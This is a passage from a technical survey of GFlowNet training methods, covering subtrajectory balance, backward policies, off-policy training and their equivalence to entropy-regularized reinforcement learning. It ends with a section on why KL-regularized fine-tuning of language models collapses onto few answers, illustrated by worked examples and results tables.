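and the loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides. A segment of one step gives detailed balance, and a complete trajectory gives trajectory balance. Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability*, average the losses of all the segments, giving a segment of k steps a weight proportional to w^k. (They write w as λ, but it has nothing to do with the regularization weight.) A value of w close to zero leaves only the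 single steps, and a very large one leaves only the complete trajectory. An eight-step trajectory has 36 segments, yet the extra cost is small because the network still evaluates each object only once.

As in detailed balance, the network again has to learn the flows through partial objects. The learned flow through an object can replace the randomly sampled rest of the path, which makes the gradient less noisy. However, it also biases the gradient until it becomes accurate.

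Madan and colleagues measured the bias and noise of the gradients on an 8-by-8 grid, comparing gradients from 64 trajectories with gradients from 1,024. The small-batch gradient was closest to its own large-batch gradient for detailed balance and furthest for trajectory balance, with subtrajectory balance in between. They then used the large-batch gradient of trajectory balance as the reference for all three. In the middle of training, the small-batch gradient of subtrajectory balance was closer to this reference than that of trajectory balance itself, so subtrajectory balance added less error through bias than it removed by reducing noise.

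The benefit of subtrajectory balance was clearest when rewards were sparse. With a background reward of 0.0001, trajectory balance missed some modes on every grid larger than 8 by 8, whereas subtrajectory balance still performed well. But for samplers of continuous objects, Choi, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling*, cite earlier work in which subtrajectory balance was less stable. They got the best results by training the policy with trajectory balance alone and using subtrajectory balance only for the flows.

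### Training without an estimate of Z

A bad estimate of Z can also reverse the direction of a trajectory balance update. In the two-letter example, a policy that chooses uniformly at each step takes the path through A to AB a quarter of the time. With the true Z of 8, the left side of the equation is 2 and the right side is 1, so training makes the path less likely. If the network's estimate of Z is 2, the left side is 0.5, and training makes the path more likely.

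Zhang, Rainone and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*, ran into this problem when they trained one network to schedule many different computing jobs. Each job has its own Z, and log Z might be in the tens for one job and in the thousands for another, which makes it hard to predict. Their solution starts from the fact that every trajectory supplies its own estimate of log Z:

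ζ(τ) = log R(x) + log P_B(τ|x) − log P_F(τ)

For an exact sampler, these estimates all agree. The *log-partition variance loss* is therefore the squared difference between ζ(τ) and the average ζ of a batch of trajectories, so the network does not have to learn Z. Under the equal-choice policy, the estimate of Z is 16 from the path to AA, 4 from each path to AB, and 8 from the path to BB, and the average loss is 0.33. At the exact solution, every path gives an estimate of 8 and the loss is zero.

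*VarGrad* (Richter, Boustati and colleagues, 2020) had already used the variance of a log-ratio as a loss in statistics, so many papers also call the GFlowNet version VarGrad. *GFlowPO* (2026), which searches for good prompts for language models, uses this loss because learning log Z was unstable. The loss needs several trajectories for the same job or prompt, since a single trajectory has no variance.

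### Choosing the backward policy

Any valid backward policy leads to the same distribution over finished objects, as in the earlier example where AB's flow could be split freely. The choice of backward policy does affect how often the sampler takes each path and how hard the forward policy is to learn.

The simplest backward policy is a fixed uniform one, which gives every parent the same probability. This doesn't make all paths equally likely. Suppose a builder adds three letters, again ignoring their order, and makes the object with two As and one B. Its parents are AA, which has one path leading to it, and AB, which has two. A uniform policy gives AA a probability of 1/2, so the order A, A, B gets 1/2 and the other two orders get 1/4 each. A *maximum-entropy* backward policy gives AA a probability of 1/3 instead, which makes all three orders equally likely.

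With a fixed backward policy, only one forward policy is correct, and it may be complicated. Learning both policies together can lead to whichever solution is easiest for the network to represent. On a 64-by-64 grid, Malkin and colleagues found that learning both was much faster. The trained sampler tended to make all its moves in one direction before moving in the other, perhaps because a rule like "keep going right or stop" is easy to represent. For molecules, they kept the backward policy uniform because it is difficult to build a network that treats different descriptions of the same molecule alike.

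Learning both policies has a cost, because the forward policy then chases a moving target. Gritsaev, Morozov and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization*, proposed a more orderly procedure that alternates between two steps:

1. Sample trajectories from the forward policy, and adjust the backward policy to make those trajectories more likely. The loss is −Σ log P_B(s|s′), summed over the steps of each trajectory.
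2. Adjust the forward policy with any GFlowNet loss, using the new backward policy.

If the sampler reaches AB through A three-quarters of the time, the first step moves P_B(A|AB) towards 3/4. The forward policy then only has to correct how often it makes AB, and can keep making it mostly through A. Gritsaev and colleagues prove that the average of the forward policies converges to a correct sampler if the backward policy stabilizes and the forward policy keeps up with it.

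Gritsaev and colleagues compared this likelihood-maximizing method with a uniform policy, joint training, the maximum-entropy policy and a "pessimistic" policy that favours known paths to high-reward objects. On a four-dimensional grid with 20 positions per side, their method converged fastest with detailed balance and about as fast as joint training with subtrajectory balance. With trajectory balance and very low background rewards, none of the five converged. Their method also found modes faster when the builder assembled molecules atom by atom. But on the docking task, where the builder uses ready-made fragments, no alternative found significantly more modes than the uniform policy. They suspect that the fragments already give the task so much structure that a more sophisticated backward policy helps little. A uniform policy therefore seems a reasonable default when the building blocks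 are well chosen.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* that after T training steps the expected loss is of order ε² + 1/T, where ε is a residual error, and that a symmetric version of the KL divergence is of order ε + 1/√T. Training for a hundred times as many steps therefore shrinks the 1/T term in the loss bound a hundredfold, but the 1/√T term in the divergence bound only tenfold. These rates hold for backward policies that are fixed or trained with the balance loss. They hold for a backward policy with its own separate updates only if those updates shrink fast enough. The theorem also assumes smoothness, uniform coverage of the objects, and a training distribution that is fixed or changes in a controlled way.

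When each object has only one parent, as in text written from left to right, the backward probability is always 1, so there is no backward policy to choose. Trajectory balance then reduces to an older reinforcement-learning loss called path consistency learning.

### Choosing the training trajectories

Like flow matching, the balance losses can learn off-policy. There are several common ways to get trajectories that the current policy would rarely produce:

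- Flatten the forward policy, or mix it with random moves. Madan and colleagues replace the policy with a uniformly random choice for a small share of the steps.
- Keep past trajectories in a *replay buffer* and train on them again, so that a rare discovery contributes to many updates.
- Start from a good finished object and use the backward policy to take it apart, which gives a plausible path to it.

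Many other methods need *importance weighting* to learn from such data, which means multiplying each trajectory's contribution by its probability under the correct distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. This weight is a product of the ratios at each step. If each of 20 steps is 1.5 times as likely under the correct distribution, the weight is about 3,300, and a few trajectories can dominate the training signal. GFlowNet losses don't need these weights because an exact solution has zero loss however often each trajectory appears.

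The choice still matters before training reaches that point, and for networks that can't represent the exact solution. Extra random moves may also be wasted. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives an example in which random exploration keeps drawing samples from a region the network has already learned, while the network misrepresents other regions with high rewards. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) also points out that the usual gradient formula treats the training distribution as fixed, although in practice it normally changes with the policy.

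### The relation to variational inference

*Variational inference* is a family of statistical methods that fit a convenient distribution to one that is hard to sample from, by minimizing a divergence between the two. In hierarchical variational inference, a sample from the convenient distribution is built through a sequence of random choices, as in a GFlowNet. Deleu shows that a hierarchical variational model can be rewritten as a GFlowNet, and vice versa.

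Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, also connected the training methods. The backward policy turns the target distribution over objects into a target distribution over paths, R(x)P_B(τ|x)/Z. Write δ(τ) for the logarithm inside the trajectory-balance loss. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The loss is δ(τ)², so its gradient with respect to the forward policy is 2δ(τ)∇log P_F(τ).
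2. The reverse KL from the policy's paths to the target paths is the average of δ(τ) over the policy's own samples, with the true Z. Its gradient is the average of δ(τ)∇log P_F(τ). (Differentiating also produces the average of ∇log P_F(τ), but this is zero because probabilities always sum to 1.)
3. If training also uses the policy's own samples, the two average gradients are therefore the same, except for a factor of 2.

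*On-policy* training, which uses only the policy's own samples, thus pushes the forward policy in the same average direction as reverse KL. The estimate of log Z acts as a *baseline*, a number that reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its average. The reversed updates that Zhang and colleagues worried about should therefore cancel out over a large enough on-policy batch, though they can still harm training in a small one. The match with reverse KL doesn't extend to a backward policy learned on-policy, which gets a different gradient from trajectory balance.

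Off-policy training averages over trajectories drawn from a distribution other than the current policy's, so the match with reverse KL no longer holds. This can help when the policy rarely finds a mode. If it takes the path to that mode once in a million tries, on-policy training will almost never reach it, but making the path a tenth of a replay buffer gives it 100,000 times as much weight in the average.

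Whitammer and colleagues tested this on a problem in which a sampler must draw graphs of the dependencies among variables in proportion to how well each graph explains some data. They used at most five variables, so they could compute the target distribution exactly. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the sampler's distribution and the target, which is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.69 when the two do not overlap.

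| Training method | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy with importance weights | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

The two on-policy methods gave nearly identical results, as the theory predicts. With five variables, off-policy data made trajectory balance about 500 times more accurate but made reverse KL much worse, presumably because the importance weights are noisy. There are only about 29,000 graphs with five variables, so covering them well is much easier than covering 10^16 molecules. Still, off-policy trajectory balance also gave the best fit on the docking task. In these experiments, the advantage of GFlowNet training over variational inference is that it can learn from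 off-policy trajectories, and training purely on-policy loses most of that advantage.

*f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) extends this approach from reverse KL to a family of divergences, and to both on-policy and off-policy data.

### Continuous objects and diffusion samplers

The same equations work for objects described by continuous numbers, such as the positions of a molecule's atoms, except that probability densities replace probabilities and Z becomes an integral. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) proves that the gradient relation with KL also holds here. A uniform backward policy has no obvious equivalent, however, because a point may have infinitely many parents. *Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks* (2026), which generates scenarios of severe market losses, therefore trains the backward policy jointly.

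*Diffusion samplers*, like the diffusion models behind image generators, start from random noise and turn it into a finished sample through many small, noisy steps. Their natural backward policy is a fixed process that gradually turns a finished sample back into noise. Unlike image generators, they learn from a reward function, often exp(−energy) for a physical system, rather than from examples. They can learn with trajectory balance by treating each sequence of noisy steps as a trajectory.

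Choi and colleagues tested such samplers on a mixture of 40 separate Gaussian clusters and measured the Sinkhorn distance, roughly how far the samples would have to move to match the target distribution. In two dimensions, and without the gradient of the reward, on-policy trajectory balance scored 607 and a method that minimizes reverse KL directly scored 596. Both had collapsed onto a few clusters. Adding a replay buffer that favours samples the policy makes too rarely reduced the distance for trajectory balance to 6.5.

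In five dimensions the buffer helped much less, reducing the distance from 3,110 to only 2,814. The buffer can't replay clusters that the policy never finds, so Choi and colleagues added *sequential Monte Carlo*, which moves a population of partial samples forward together, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. Training on these samples as well as the buffer reduced the distance to 83. When the samplers could use the reward's gradient, the gains were smaller and less consistent. On a 50-dimensional version, the buffer alone increased the distance slightly, from 3,904 to 4,284, while the combination reduced it to 3,579.

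Other recent work on samplers also favours off-policy training. *Data-to-Energy Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) uses a replay buffer for 80% of its training in most experiments, and regularly improves the stored samples with small random moves guided by the target's gradient. *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (2026) reports that off-policy trajectory balance matched or beat on-policy methods on every measure in its synthetic tests, and that the gains were largest on targets with many modes.

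Other training methods compete strongly with GFlowNet losses. *WASABI* (Salazar, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion sampler by reducing the KL divergence with a technique that gradually moves the whole distribution towards its target. On alanine dipeptide, a small molecule often used as a benchmark, this method outperformed the best reported methods with an estimated 3.3 times fewer energy evaluations.

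## The case that GFlowNets are entropy-regularized reinforcement learning

Many of these losses look like older reinforcement-learning algorithms. Bengio and colleagues noticed the resemblance in 2021 and proved that entropy-regularized reinforcement learning gives the same sampler as a GFlowNet if only one path leads to each object. They found that when there are several paths, the reinforcement-learning sampler favours the objects with the most paths. *GFlowNet Foundations* concluded that the equivalence holds only for trees. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023) showed that this conclusion was wrong. A suitable reward at each construction step removes the bias, so the two methods have the same solution on any graph without loops.

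### Soft values

Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, or soft reinforcement learning, adds up the rewards along a path. At each step it also adds a bonus, which is λ times the entropy of the policy's choice at that point. The *soft value* V(s) is the highest total a policy can expect from s onwards, and Q(s→s′) is the same total if the policy starts with the step to s′. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones (no "discount"), the two satisfy

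Q(s→s′) = r(s→s′) + V(s′)

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s→s′)/λ)

where r is the reward for the step and the sum runs over all the steps available at s. The best policy takes each step with probability exp((Q(s→s′) − V(s))/λ). As λ approaches zero, V(s) approaches the largest Q, and we are back to ordinary reward maximization.

In the two-letter example, with λ = 1 and a single reward of log R(x) for finishing, the builder can go from A to AA for a reward of log 4 or to AB for log 2, so V(A) = log(4 + 2) = log 6. Similarly, V(B) = log(2 + 2) = log 4. The policy therefore starts with A 60% of the time and makes AA, AB and BB in 40%, 40% and 20% of draws, as the path-counting policy did.

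### The correction

Tiapkin and colleagues choose a backward policy, hold it fixed, and set the rewards as follows:

- each construction step from s to s′ earns log P_B(s|s′)
- finishing at x earns log R(x)

With λ = 1 and no discount, the best soft policy is the GFlowNet's forward policy, and each soft value V(s) is the logarithm of the flow F(s).

A probability is at most 1, so the correction log P_B is zero or negative, and it reduces the reward for entering an object that has other parents. In the example, only AB has two parents. If P_B gives each parent probability 1/2, either step into AB adds −log 2, which cancels the final reward of log 2 for AB. V(A) becomes log(4 + 1) = log 5 and V(B) becomes log(1 + 2) = log 3.

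| | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value of A | log 6 | log 5 |
| Soft value of B | log 4 | log 3 |
| Soft value of the start | log 10 | log 8 |
| Probability of AA | 40% | 50% |
| Probability of AB | 40% | 25% |
| Probability of BB | 20% | 25% |

The corrected values are the logarithms of the flows 5, 3 and 8 that we found earlier by conserving flow. The general proof works backwards from the finished objects.

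1. At a finished object, V(x) = log R(x), which is log F(x).
2. Take an unfinished object s and suppose that V(s′) = log F(s′) for all its children. Then Q(s→s′) = log P_B(s|s′) + log F(s′). Since P_B(s|s′) is the share of the flow into s′ that comes from s, this equals log F(s→s′).
3. V(s) is therefore the logarithm of the sum of the flows out of s, and by conservation that sum is F(s).
4. The policy takes the step with probability exp(Q(s→s′) − V(s)) = F(s→s′)/F(s), which is the GFlowNet's rule.

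Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, give a shorter argument. The optimal soft policy takes each complete path with probability proportional to exp(total reward/λ). At λ = 1, with the corrected total reward, this exponential equals R(x)P_B(τ|x), which sums to R(x) over all paths to x, as in trajectory balance. Because the argument uses only the total reward along each path, a designer can spread the correction over the steps in any way and can also reward partial objects.

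The correction can also be explained in terms of entropy. The usual bonus rewards variety among *paths*, and the correction cancels the part that comes from building the same object in different ways. In the example, the exact sampler has a path entropy of 1.21, and the correction subtracts 0.17 on average, leaving 1.04, the entropy of the sampler's distribution over finished objects.

*Maximum entropy GFlowNets with soft Q-learning* (Mohammadpour, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) also gives an exact relation, using the number of paths n(s) that lead to each partial object s. The correction for a step from s to s′ is log n(s) − log n(s′). Along a path to a finished object x, these terms cancel to leave −log n(x), which divides the final reward by the number of paths to x. For the ten-letter object with 252 orders, this subtracts log 252, or about 5.5, from the log reward. The correction corresponds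 to the maximum-entropy backward policy described earlier. Counting paths is hard on a large graph, but solving a second soft reinforcement-learning problem that runs through the graph in reverse can provide the counts.

### Why the early comparisons were unfair

The weight λ has to match the correction. If we keep the same rewards but set λ to 0.5, every reward counts double, so the policy weights each path by R(x)²P_B(τ|x)². Squaring R(x) sharpens the target, but squaring P_B overcorrects for objects with several paths. AA, AB and BB come out at 73%, 9% and 18%, whereas sampling in proportion to R² would give 67%, 17% and 17%. Multiplying the step rewards by λ fixes this.

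Tiapkin and colleagues point out that the 2021 experiments used neither the right entropy weight (λ = 1) nor the step rewards. PPO ran with λ below 1, and Soft Actor-Critic adjusted its own λ during training, so both were trained toward a different distribution from the GFlowNet's. Their failure to match R(x)/Z on the grid shows what a user would have got from the standard algorithms at the time, but it is weak evidence about what soft reinforcement learning can do when set up to sample from that target.

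Tiapkin and colleagues also prove that the soft value of any policy π at the start is

V^π(s₀) = log Z − KL(paths of π ‖ target paths)

where the target probability of a path is R(x)P_B(τ|x)/Z. The path-counting policy, for example, scores 2.03 under the corrected rewards, against a maximum of log 8, or 2.08. The gap of about 0.05 is its KL divergence from the target. The divergence between the distributions over finished objects can never be larger than this gap, so a nearly optimal soft policy is also a nearly correct sampler.

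Maximizing the corrected soft value is therefore the same as minimizing the reverse KL over paths. On average, on-policy trajectory balance updates the forward policy in the same direction, so it is a *policy-gradient* method, the standard way to improve a policy directly from its own samples. *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* (2024) trains GFlowNets this way and shows that one version of its method is equivalent to soft Q-learning on the policy's own samples.

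### Trajectory balance as path consistency learning

Path consistency learning is a soft reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017, four years older than GFlowNets. It compares the estimated soft values at the two ends of a stretch of path from s to s′ and squares the error

V(s′) − V(s) + Σ [r − λ log π]

where the sum runs over the steps in between. Deleu and colleagues substitute λ log F for V and λ log P_B for r. The error becomes

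λ log [ F(s′)P_B(σ) / (F(s)P_F(σ)) ]

where P_B(σ) and P_F(σ) are the backward and forward probabilities of the stretch σ. Its square is λ² times the subtrajectory-balance loss. For a complete path it is λ² times the trajectory-balance loss.

We can check this on the untrained network from the earlier table, which had an estimate of 12 for Z and gave every step probability 1/2. On the path through A to AB, the value at the end is log 2, the value at the start is log 12, the step rewards add up to −log 2, and the log probabilities add up to −log 4. The error is log 2 − log 12 − log 2 + log 4 = −log 3, and its square is 1.21, the same loss as before.

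Detailed balance, which applies to single steps, corresponds to soft Q-learning. Tiapkin and colleagues derive the detailed-balance loss from a soft Q-network with a *dueling* design, which estimates the value of each state separately from the relative merits of its next steps. The remaining differences are mostly engineering choices, as their version has a fixed backward policy, a replay buffer, and a slowly updated copy of the network that supplies the training targets. The equivalence also explains why GFlowNet losses compare logarithms, since soft values are log flows. Earlier papers had justified the logarithms only as a way to keep the numbers manageable.

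### Does soft reinforcement learning work as well?

Tiapkin and colleagues compared GFlowNet losses with Munchausen DQN, a variant of soft Q-learning that adds a fraction of the log probability of the chosen step to its training target. This term weakens the entropy bonus, so they raised λ from 1 to about 1.18 to compensate. They trained all methods on the same number of trajectories.

On two- and four-dimensional grids with a background reward of 0.001, Munchausen DQN converged faster than trajectory, detailed and subtrajectory balance when all four used a uniform backward policy. When the GFlowNet methods also learned the backward policy, subtrajectory balance did better in some cases, but trajectory and detailed balance were still slower.

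The docking experiments used reward exponents of 4, 8, 10 and 16. Munchausen DQN achieved a higher correlation between log reward and log probability than trajectory balance and detailed balance. Its correlation was about the same as that of subtrajectory balance, or slightly lower at an exponent of 4, and it found more modes than all three. On 120-bit strings with 60 target patterns, it matched or beat all three losses in four of the five settings and lost to subtrajectory balance in the fifth.

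Munchausen DQN also had a prioritized replay buffer, which the GFlowNet losses lacked, and this could explain some of its advantage. Tiapkin and colleagues tested this by running plain soft Q-learning without a buffer on the grids. It converged faster than the full versions in two dimensions and more slowly in four, so the buffer helped on the harder problems but did not fully explain the good results.

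Deleu and colleagues tested the equivalence more directly by comparing each GFlowNet loss with its reinforcement-learning counterpart. In one task the policy assigned values to six variables in any order. Trajectory balance and path consistency learning performed alike, as did detailed balance and soft Q-learning. This task doesn't test the correction, though, because every complete assignment has 6! = 720 paths. Path counting therefore multiplies all the weights by the same number and causes no bias.

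In a larger task, where the number of paths did vary, the policy built evolutionary trees for a set of species by merging smaller trees. Trees that needed fewer mutations received a higher reward. The table gives the correlation between a tree's log probability and its total reward on six data sets, measured on 1,000 random trees.

| Data set | Trajectory balance | Path consistency | Detailed balance | Soft Q-learning | Soft Actor-Critic |
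|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The gap between a GFlowNet loss and its reinforcement learning counterpart is never more than about 0.04, while the gap between whole-path and single-step methods on the third data set is more than 0.2. Whether a method compares single steps or complete paths mattered more here than which field it came from. Soft Actor-Critic, which has no GFlowNet counterpart, was often worse, and its training was unstable on another task, so a correct reward doesn't make every soft algorithm a good sampler.

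The equivalence also lets GFlowNets use tools from reinforcement learning. *Improving GFlowNets with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Morozov, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) uses a search algorithm that looks several steps ahead and passes soft values back up the tree, much as TreeSample did, but with log P_B added at each step. On four-dimensional grids, the search reduced the number of trajectories needed to approach the target. Training with the search helped even when the finished sampler ran without it. On bit strings with up to 2 × 10^22 states, searching only at sampling time improved the correlation with reward in all four settings, though sometimes only slightly. Searching during sampling requires extra network evaluations at every step of every sample.

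### Graphs with loops

The induction proof needs an order in which every object comes before its children. No such order exists if a builder can undo its steps or rearrange a finished object, as when it solves a puzzle by swapping pieces. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues, 2025) extends the equivalence to these cases, with the same rewards and λ = 1.

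On a graph with loops, flow has to be defined as the expected number of times a policy uses a step, rather than the probability that it uses the step at all. Suppose each run enters b once from outside the loop, then moves to c, where it either stops or returns to b, each with probability 1/2. Half of all runs return at least once, so under the probability definition 1.5 units would flow into b but only 1 would flow out. On average, the policy returns to b once per run and steps from b to c twice, so under the expected-count definition 2 units flow in and 2 flow out. The two definitions agree on a graph without loops, because no run can visit an object twice.

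A fixed backward policy still determines exactly one correct forward policy, whose expected path length is finite but may be very large. Morozov and colleagues had used an almost uniform backward policy on a small grid, but on a four-dimensional grid with 20 positions per side it gave paths too long to be practical, so they had to learn the backward policy. When they did so with the usual logarithmic losses, the average path kept getting longer during training.

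The expected path length equals the total flow through all the intermediate states, divided by Z, so their solution adds a small penalty on flow to shorten the paths. With detailed balance on permutations of 20 elements, a penalty weight of 0.001 gave an average path of 3.2 steps and a 6.4% error in the average reward, while a weight of 0.00001 gave 7.6 steps and a 3.5% error. The equivalence theorem still holds on such graphs, but its main assumption is a fixed backward policy, which results on the larger grid ruled out.

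### When a random policy is enough

*Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (He, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) links GFlowNets to reinforcement learning without an entropy bonus. The paper uses *policy evaluation*, which estimates the average reward a given policy will earn from each state, without trying to improve the policy. It evaluates a policy that picks every step uniformly at random and recovers the flows from the results.

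The method relies on the fact that multiplying an average by the number of things averaged gives their sum. Each step on a path to a state s has a ratio, which is the number of choices available before the step divided by the number of parents of the state after it. Let g be the product of these ratios along the path. The method multiplies each final reward by its g, evaluates the random policy on the scaled rewards, and divides each state's value by that state's g.

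In the two-letter example there are always two choices, and only AB has two parents, so g is 4 for AA and BB and 2 for AB, A and B. The scaled rewards are 16 for AA, 4 for AB and 8 for BB. A random builder averages (16 + 4)/2 = 10 from A and (4 + 8)/2 = 6 from B. Dividing these averages by g = 2 gives the correct flows, 5 and 3. The average from the start is 8, which equals Z.

This works because both paths to AB have the same g. On a tree the condition always holds, since there is only one path to each object. On the standard grid it fails, because a path along the boundary has fewer choices than a path through the middle to the same cell. For this reason, He and colleagues slightly changed some of their test tasks. In one, a builder that normally adds letters to either end of a sequence could add them only to the back while all the letters in the sequence were the same.

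On DNA sequences, the method found about as many modes as GFlowNet losses and soft Q-learning. On RNA sequences it found more, and its accuracy was close to 100%. Accuracy here is the average reward of the samples divided by the average reward under the target distribution, capped at 100%. A policy that always produced the highest-reward object would also score 100%, so the number of modes is more informative.

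The method has the practical advantage of evaluating a fixed policy, so the network's target doesn't change during training. But its data come from random construction. If only one object in a billion is good, random construction will hardly ever produce one, and the network's estimates of good objects' rewards will have to be extrapolated from poor objects. The result seems more useful for understanding flows than as a general replacement for GFlowNet training. The method also uses only policy evaluation from reinforcement learning, not policy improvement.

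### What the equivalence leaves out

Defenders of GFlowNets as a separate method can point to the backward policy, which the theorem holds fixed but GFlowNets can learn together with the forward policy. In soft reinforcement learning, learning the backward policy would change the rewards while the learner is still adapting to them. Tiapkin and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest treating the problem as a game in which one player sets the rewards and the other learns a policy for them. When they simply trained the backward policy with the Munchausen loss, this didn't speed up convergence, although learning it did help with the GFlowNet losses.

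Gritsaev and colleagues narrow this gap by alternating between the two policies. They update the backward policy separately, so any soft reinforcement-learning algorithm can update the forward policy. In many applications the gap hardly matters, because people use a uniform backward policy anyway. It matters most on graphs with loops, where a poor fixed backward policy can make the paths impractically long.

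A second reply is that soft reinforcement learning samples correctly only if the designer knows about the correction. The backward policy that supplies the correction came from GFlowNet research, and nobody added it to the reward until 2023. Deleu and colleagues recommend always including it, even though trees and tasks with equal path counts don't need it. The flow view seems to have made a real contribution to finding the correction, but applying it takes only one extra term in the reward.

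The flow view also led to losses that were new to reinforcement learning. In 2022 Deleu and others derived a version of detailed balance for causal graphs, where every partial graph is already a valid object and the network doesn't need to learn flows. Deleu and colleagues later showed that this loss is equivalent to soft Q-learning, but only by constructing a new form of soft Q-learning. Trajectory balance is less original, since it is path consistency learning with corrected rewards.

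The exact results for both approaches assume that each step has only one possible outcome, as when a program adds a chosen fragment to a molecule. Soft reinforcement learning is routinely used where outcomes are random, but like GFlowNets, it doesn't guarantee sampling x with probability R(x)/Z there. According to Deleu and colleagues, there is no agreed way to guarantee a correct sampler when outcomes are random and several paths lead to the same object.

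On this evidence, flows and soft values differ mostly in name, as do many of the losses. The methods do differ in their targets. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes for the best object, uncorrected soft reinforcement learning spreads probability over paths, and a GFlowNet spreads it over finished objects. An experiment in which a GFlowNet produces more variety than PPO with almost no entropy bonus therefore compares targets more than algorithms. A fairer comparison uses a soft algorithm with the corrected reward and the matching λ. In tests by Tiapkin and colleagues and by Deleu and colleagues, the best of these algorithms did about as well as the GFlowNet losses.

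## The case that the target matters more than the algorithm

Developers who fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning usually maximize a score minus a penalty for straying from a fixed *reference model*, which is normally the model they started with. Because of the penalty, training pushes the model to match a particular distribution of answers rather than to find the single best one. GX-Chen and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this distribution often has little variety. If so, a better training algorithm would only make the model match that low-variety distribution more closely.

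### The target behind a KL penalty

Write r(y) for the score of an answer y, π_ref for the reference model and λ for the weight on the penalty. Training maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Now define the distribution

p(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A few lines of algebra connect the two:

1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = λ log p(y) − λ log π_ref(y) + λ log Z.
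2. Put this into J and write out the penalty as the average of λ log π(y) − λ log π_ref(y). The terms with π_ref cancel.
3. What remains is J(π) = λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ p).

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing J is the same as minimizing the reverse KL from the policy to p. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues prove this in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022). They point out that it also holds when the network can represent only some policies, so the best of those is the one with the smallest reverse KL to p. In GFlowNet terms, the target is R(y)/Z with R(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ).

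Suppose a prompt asks for an Australian mammal. The reference model answers "kangaroo" 45% of the time, "wombat" 5% and "emu" 50%. The two mammals score 1, and "emu" scores 0 because it is a bird.

| Target | Kangaroo | Wombat | Emu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| λ = 1 | 66% | 7% | 27% |
| λ = 0.5 | 79% | 9% | 12% |
| λ = 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0.005% |

A smaller penalty removes the wrong answer, but "kangaroo" stays nine times as likely as "wombat" throughout.

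### What the odds imply

GX-Chen and colleagues explain this by comparing two answers under the target. Z cancels, which leaves

p(y₁)/p(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/λ)

If two answers differ in reward by 0.1 and λ is 0.001, the second factor is e^100, or about 3 × 10^43. Even if the lower-scoring answer were a trillion times as likely under the reference model, it would practically never appear. A learned reward model rarely gives two good answers exactly the same score, so at low λ the target usually puts nearly all its probability on one answer.

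If the rewards are equal, the second factor is 1 and the odds are those of the reference model at any λ. Equal rewards are usual in mathematics and programming, where a checker marks each answer right or wrong. A ratio of nine to one is mild, because full solutions are long and two correct ones can easily differ in reference probability by a factor of a million.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, λ determines which answer is more likely. In one simulation, the common answer had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one a reward of 1. Their log probabilities under the reference model were −4.05 and −5.95, so the formula gives them equal probability at λ = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. Consistent with this, the trained policy gave the higher probability to the common answer at λ = 0.15 and to the rarer one at 0.10.

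Some developers penalize the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), hoping to cover more modes. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this leads to a different target, λπ_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. At λ = 0.1, this target would give "emu" a probability of about 5% instead of 0.005%, but "kangaroo" would still be nine times as likely as "wombat". Training with a forward-KL penalty also isn't equivalent to minimizing a forward KL to some fixed target, so the usual "mode-covering" intuition doesn't apply.

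### Changing the reward to change the target

If the target is the problem, the obvious remedy is to choose another one. GX-Chen and colleagues propose *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation*, or MARA, which changes the rewards in each training batch:

1. Choose a threshold τ above which an answer counts as good.
2. Among the good answers in the batch, take the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
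3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + λ(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)), and leave the other rewards alone.

The added term cancels the reference model's preference, so all good answers become equally likely under the target. With λ = 0.1 and "kangaroo" as the anchor, the reward for "wombat" rises from 1 to 1.22, which brings both answers to 50%.

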